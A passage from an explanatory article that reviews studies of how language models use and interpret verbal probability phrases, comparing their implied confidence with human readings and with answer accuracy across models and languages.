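| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Suppose a writer and a reader both follow the official scale in Directive 203 perfectly, and the reader always takes the middle of the band. If the end bands run to 0 and 100, the same arithmetic gives an average error of 4.6 points. GPT-5.5's average error was about the same without any scale.

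Four of the 19 models did worse than always answering 50, and the results for one of them, Mistral 7B, were indistinguishable from random pairing. Larger models generally did better. In the GPT-5 family, the error was 4.6 points for the full-size GPT-5, 9.0 for a "mini" version and 26.8 for a "nano" one, though a few models per family can't establish a rule. The larger models were also more consistent in their wording. GPT-5.4 nearly always gave the same phrase for the same number, while Gemma 4 8B gave about three different phrases in five tries.

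A low error means only that a model is consistent with itself. A model that used "likely" for 20 percent and translated "likely" back as 20 percent would score perfectly but mislead nearly everyone who read its answers.

### Phrases beside right and wrong answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found a much wider gap between models and people. They compiled human averages for 115 phrases from earlier studies, including Lichtenstein and Newman's. Then they had models use such phrases when answering test questions and calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was right. A phrase that often accompanied wrong answers got a low number. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science exam questions, in percent.

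| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92 | 100 |
| Sure | 83 | 84 |
| I think | 63 | 71 |
| Almost certain | 92 | 68 |
| Very likely | 85 | 36 |
| Likely | 66 | 0 |

GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested, and in that study it followed the human order. The two results are compatible because a model can interpret "likely" as people do and still use it mostly with wrong answers. Petridis and colleagues asked what "likely" means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o was right when it wrote the word.

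The figures for single phrases are also shaky. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 100, so the researchers may have stretched them to fill the scale, and the 0 for "likely" may mean only that it ranked lowest. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all share one value, which suggests there was little data to tell them apart. The prompt also listed phrases and told GPT-4o to use some in its answer, so the model may have added hedges it would not otherwise have used.

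Both studies found that models and people rank the phrases in roughly the same order, but that "possible" expresses a higher probability for models than for people. The models' figure is 51 percent, while the human average is 46 in Duan's study and 37 in Mosteller and Youtz's. Using only the human averages, Duan and colleagues could tell right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The averages failed on school mathematics problems, where a right answer from GPT-4o had a higher number than a wrong one only 41 percent of the time, against 50 for guessing. Numbers fitted to the model's own answers raised this to about 60 percent.

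### Choosing a phrase that matches accuracy

Users can trust a chatbot's "likely" if about 70 percent of the answers it labels "likely" are right. Knowing that people take the word to mean about 70 percent is not enough to establish that.

Tao and colleagues compared the confidence a reader would take from a model's wording with the share of its answers that were right. To estimate that confidence, they had people rate thousands of hedged answers and trained a small program to predict the ratings. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's wording was off by 48 points on average. Prompting the model to hedge if unsure reduced the error to 34 points, and from 25 points to 21 on an easier set.

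A model might still use phrases consistently in its own way, such as always writing "perhaps" when it is nearly sure, and users could learn that usage. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by repeating the question and counting how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. The confidence behind a phrase varied from one set of questions to another, and different phrases often reflected nearly the same confidence.

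Qwen3-32B was mostly distinguishing between hedging and not hedging, although the models seemed to keep their phrases in a fairly constant order. When Liu and Cohan counted sentences without any hedge as a phrase of their own, the average correlation between Qwen3-32B's phrase orders in different question sets was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation fell to 0.27 when they left those sentences out. The orderly list that models produce when asked for definitions is therefore weak evidence of how they use the phrases in answers.

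The topic of a sentence can also distort the number given to its probability phrase. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which models gave the same phrase a higher number with a statement they rated as true than with one they rated as false. The effect was much larger in models than in people. The NATO officers' opinions about Czechoslovakia may have affected their answers in the same way.

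Replacing a probability phrase with a percentage, the usual remedy for human analysts, may make a chatbot's stated confidence less reliable. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, the phrases in models' answers matched their accuracy better than the percentages the same models stated. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same advantage for phrases. One reason may be that models nearly always state confidence close to the maximum, whether the answer is right or wrong, as they did in another study that Petridis and colleagues cite.

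Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence that each expression could convey. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than most others for the least confident expressions, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most confident ones. Only seven to ten people rated the expressions in each language, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, using an English survey list to judge a chatbot's answers in Japanese would probably overstate how confident those answers sound to Japanese readers.
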